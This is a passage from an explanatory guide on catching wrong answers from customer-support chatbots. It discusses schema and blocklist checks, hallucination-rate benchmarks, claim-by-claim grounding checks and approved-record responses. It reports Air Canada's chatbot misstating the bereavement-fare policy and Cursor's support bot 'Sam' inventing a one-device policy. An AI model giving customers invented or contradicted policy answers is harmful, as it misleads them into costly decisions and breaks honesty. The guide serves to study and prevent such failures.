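The table shows how typical rules would treat this answer and the wording that Moffatt received.

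| Check | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | `answer` and `link` are strings, `days_to_apply` is an integer | Passes |
| Length cap | At most 500 characters | Passes: the passages quoted in the decision total about 370 |
| Blocklist | No slurs, threats or sexual words | Passes |
| Link check | Only pages on the airline's own website | Passes |

Stricter rules wouldn't separate this answer from a true one. The recipe app's 300-character limit would reject the answer Moffatt received, but it would also reject a correct answer of the same length. A blocklist containing "death", like the rules Apple seems to use for automatic summaries, would block nearly every useful answer about bereavement fares. A classifier trained to flag harmful text would pass a courteous reply about refunds.

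The link check passes because the address is genuine and leads to the right page, but the check doesn't compare that page with the chatbot's answer. An app that compared them would have found the mistake, because the page contradicted the answer on whether Moffatt could claim the bereavement fare after travelling.

### The policy that Cursor's support bot invented

In April 2025, a user of Cursor, an AI-powered code editor made by Anysphere, emailed the company to ask why they were repeatedly logged out when switching between computers. A support bot named "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", a policy that did not exist. According to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user didn't suspect that Sam was a bot.

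The user had posted about the problem on Reddit, where other people took the reply as official confirmation that the rules had changed. The supposed policy mattered to them because many programmers work on more than one machine. CX Network reports that Anysphere eventually said the information was wrong and blamed a hallucination, which is a false statement that a language model makes up. The source of the error is therefore known in this case, unlike in Air Canada's.

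The sentence about devices would pass all four checks as easily as the answer about fares, and it was harder for the customer to verify. Moffatt could have clicked through to a page with the real policy, but companies don't normally publish lists of policies they don't have. The bot's explanation was also plausible because the user really was being logged out.

### How often models guess

Models have improved since then, but most leading ones still guess often when they don't know something. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this with the AA-Omniscience test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover law, health, business, software and other fields, and are hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. The model can't search the web or read documents, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving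 a wrong one.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. With c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for not attempted, the test produces three scores:

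```text
accuracy           = c / (c + p + i + a)
hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
index              = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
```

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. It covers only the questions that the model didn't get right.

The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Google's models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum.

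| Model | Company | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Claude Opus 5.5's index of 48 and its hallucination rate together imply that it got about 65% of all the questions right and 17% wrong, so these figures don't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right, 58%, but only about 5% wrong. Claude would score higher on a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. For a support bot, Carbon's results look better, because a customer who gets "I don't know" can ask an employee.

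When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. The highest index score was 4.8, compared with 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon a year later. The questions have changed since then, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models score about two points lower on average on the new version, so the new questions don't explain the improvement. Progress hasn't been steady, though. The hallucination rate was 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at launch, 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor.

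A support bot should do better than these figures suggest, because it has access to the company's policies and most customers ask easier questions. The test is most relevant when those policies don't cover a question, as when Cursor's customer asked about the logouts. In such cases, the bot can either reply that it has no answer or make one up.

### Comparing each claim with a source

A grounding check uses software, usually another language model, to split the answer into separate claims. For each claim, the software finds the relevant passage in a source and checks whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

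Suppose the invented airline's policy page reads: "We offer reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. You can't apply once you have completed your trip." The answer Moffatt received contains four main claims.

| Claim in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The airline offers reduced bereavement fares | Supported |
| They are for a death in the immediate family | Supported |
| A customer who has already travelled can apply | Contradicted |
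| The deadline is 90 days after the ticket's issue date | Not mentioned |

If the app deletes only the last two claims from the half-true answer, the remaining text is accurate but doesn't tell the customer when to apply, so someone in Moffatt's position might still fly before applying. Withholding the whole answer and showing the two sentences from the policy page would be safer.

The software also needs a rule for the fourth verdict. Blocking only contradicted claims would have let Cursor's invented policy through, because a real policy document probably wouldn't mention the number of devices. A rule that blocks everything the source doesn't mention would catch the invented policy, but it would also block "I'm sorry for your loss," so the software has to recognize which sentences make a factual claim.

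Splitting an answer into separate claims can introduce errors. "If you have already travelled, apply within 90 days" might become "Customers can apply within 90 days", which drops the condition. If the airline also gives refunds on unused tickets for 90 days, the check could match the shortened claim to that rule and approve it.

Models that judge whether a source supports a text can disagree widely. In Alotaibi and colleagues' experiment on 500 Arabic summaries, Jais-70B marked many more as unfaithful than GPT-4o did, so the two must have disagreed on at least 85. At least one of them was therefore wrong about 43 or more summaries, nearly 9% of the total. The figures don't show which one, and newer models may well do better.

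Small error rates per claim add up over an answer. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and catches 90% of false ones. A correct answer with five claims would have a 14% chance of being rejected. If 200 of 10,000 such answers contained a false claim, the check would stop about 180 of those 200, along with nearly 1,400 correct answers.

For a support bot, that may still be acceptable. A wrongly blocked answer sends the customer to an employee, which takes a few minutes of staff time. Checking only answers that mention a price, a deadline or a right to a refund could reduce the number of wrongly blocked answers. The developer should first compare the check's verdicts with human verdicts on the company's own answers. Jackson and colleagues compared models with human graders when they chose one to grade AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans more closely than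 GPT-5 and two other models did.

Courts may come to expect such checks. The Munich court found that Google was "certainly capable of verifying the content of the AI Overview against the sources", according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Google hadn't done so even after the publishers complained by letter, by email and through its online form.

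### Letting the model choose an approved record

The other remedy takes the writing away from the model. Employees write and approve a set of short records, each with an identifier. The model reads the customer's question and returns only an identifier, and the app displays the matching text. The invented airline might have these four:

| Identifier | Text that the app displays |
|---|---|
| `bereavement_before` | You can ask for a bereavement fare when you book. |
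| `bereavement_after` | We can't give you a bereavement fare once you have completed your trip. |
| `unused_ticket` | You can ask for a refund on an unused ticket within 90 days of the date we issued it. |
| `no_match` | I can't answer that. Would you like to speak to an employee? |

A customer asks, "My grandmother has died. Can I fly now and apply for the lower fare later?" The right response is:

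```json
{ "record": "bereavement_after" }
```

The schema's `enum` keyword can limit the model to these four identifiers, so the customer sees a sentence the airline has approved. The model can't make up a deadline. With the same restriction, Cursor's bot couldn't have announced a one-device policy unless someone at the company had written a record about it.

But the model can still choose the wrong record. If it returns `unused_ticket`, the customer will read that they can ask for a refund within 90 days, and may well take this as a yes. The record is true but answers a different question. The mistake passes the four checks. It would also pass a grounding check, because the text matches its source exactly.

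A heading would make the error easier to notice, since a customer who sees "Refunds on unused tickets" above the text might realize that it doesn't apply to them. The developer can also run the system on a few hundred past questions for which employees have marked the right record. This measures value accuracy, and it is much easier than checking free text because there is only one field to grade.

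Another useful test is to change the order of the records and ask again. Artificial Analysis's index for models that make decisions includes a test of this kind, AA-Symmetry, which checks whether a model makes the same choice when the options are moved or reworded. The airline's app could ask the model twice, reordering the records the second time, and offer to connect the customer to an employee if the two choices differ. This would catch inconsistent choices, but not a model that chose `unused_ticket` both times.

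The `no_match` record serves the same purpose as the "unclear" option for the leftover rice. Without it, a question about a lost suitcase would get one of the other three records. Approved records also work badly for unusual cases. A customer whose step-grandmother has died needs to know whether she counts as immediate family, which none of the four records covers. It is better to send such a customer to an employee than to let the model write an answer when the question is about refunds or other rights, because a wrong answer costs money.

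Neither remedy works if the source is out of date. Suppose the airline used to accept applications for 90 days after a trip and ended this on March 1. Someone updates the web page but forgets the chatbot's record. The app will then display the old rule even when the model chooses the right record. A grounding check against the old record would approve the false answer and reject a correct one.

Something like this may have happened at Air Canada. If an employee wrote the chatbot's reply in advance, the airline was showing approved text that was wrong. An airline can prevent its chatbot from contradicting its web page by having both display the same record, and can give each record an expiry date after which the app stops showing it until someone has reviewed it. If the record is wrong, though, a customer who follows the link to check the chatbot's answer will find the same false rule on the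 web page.
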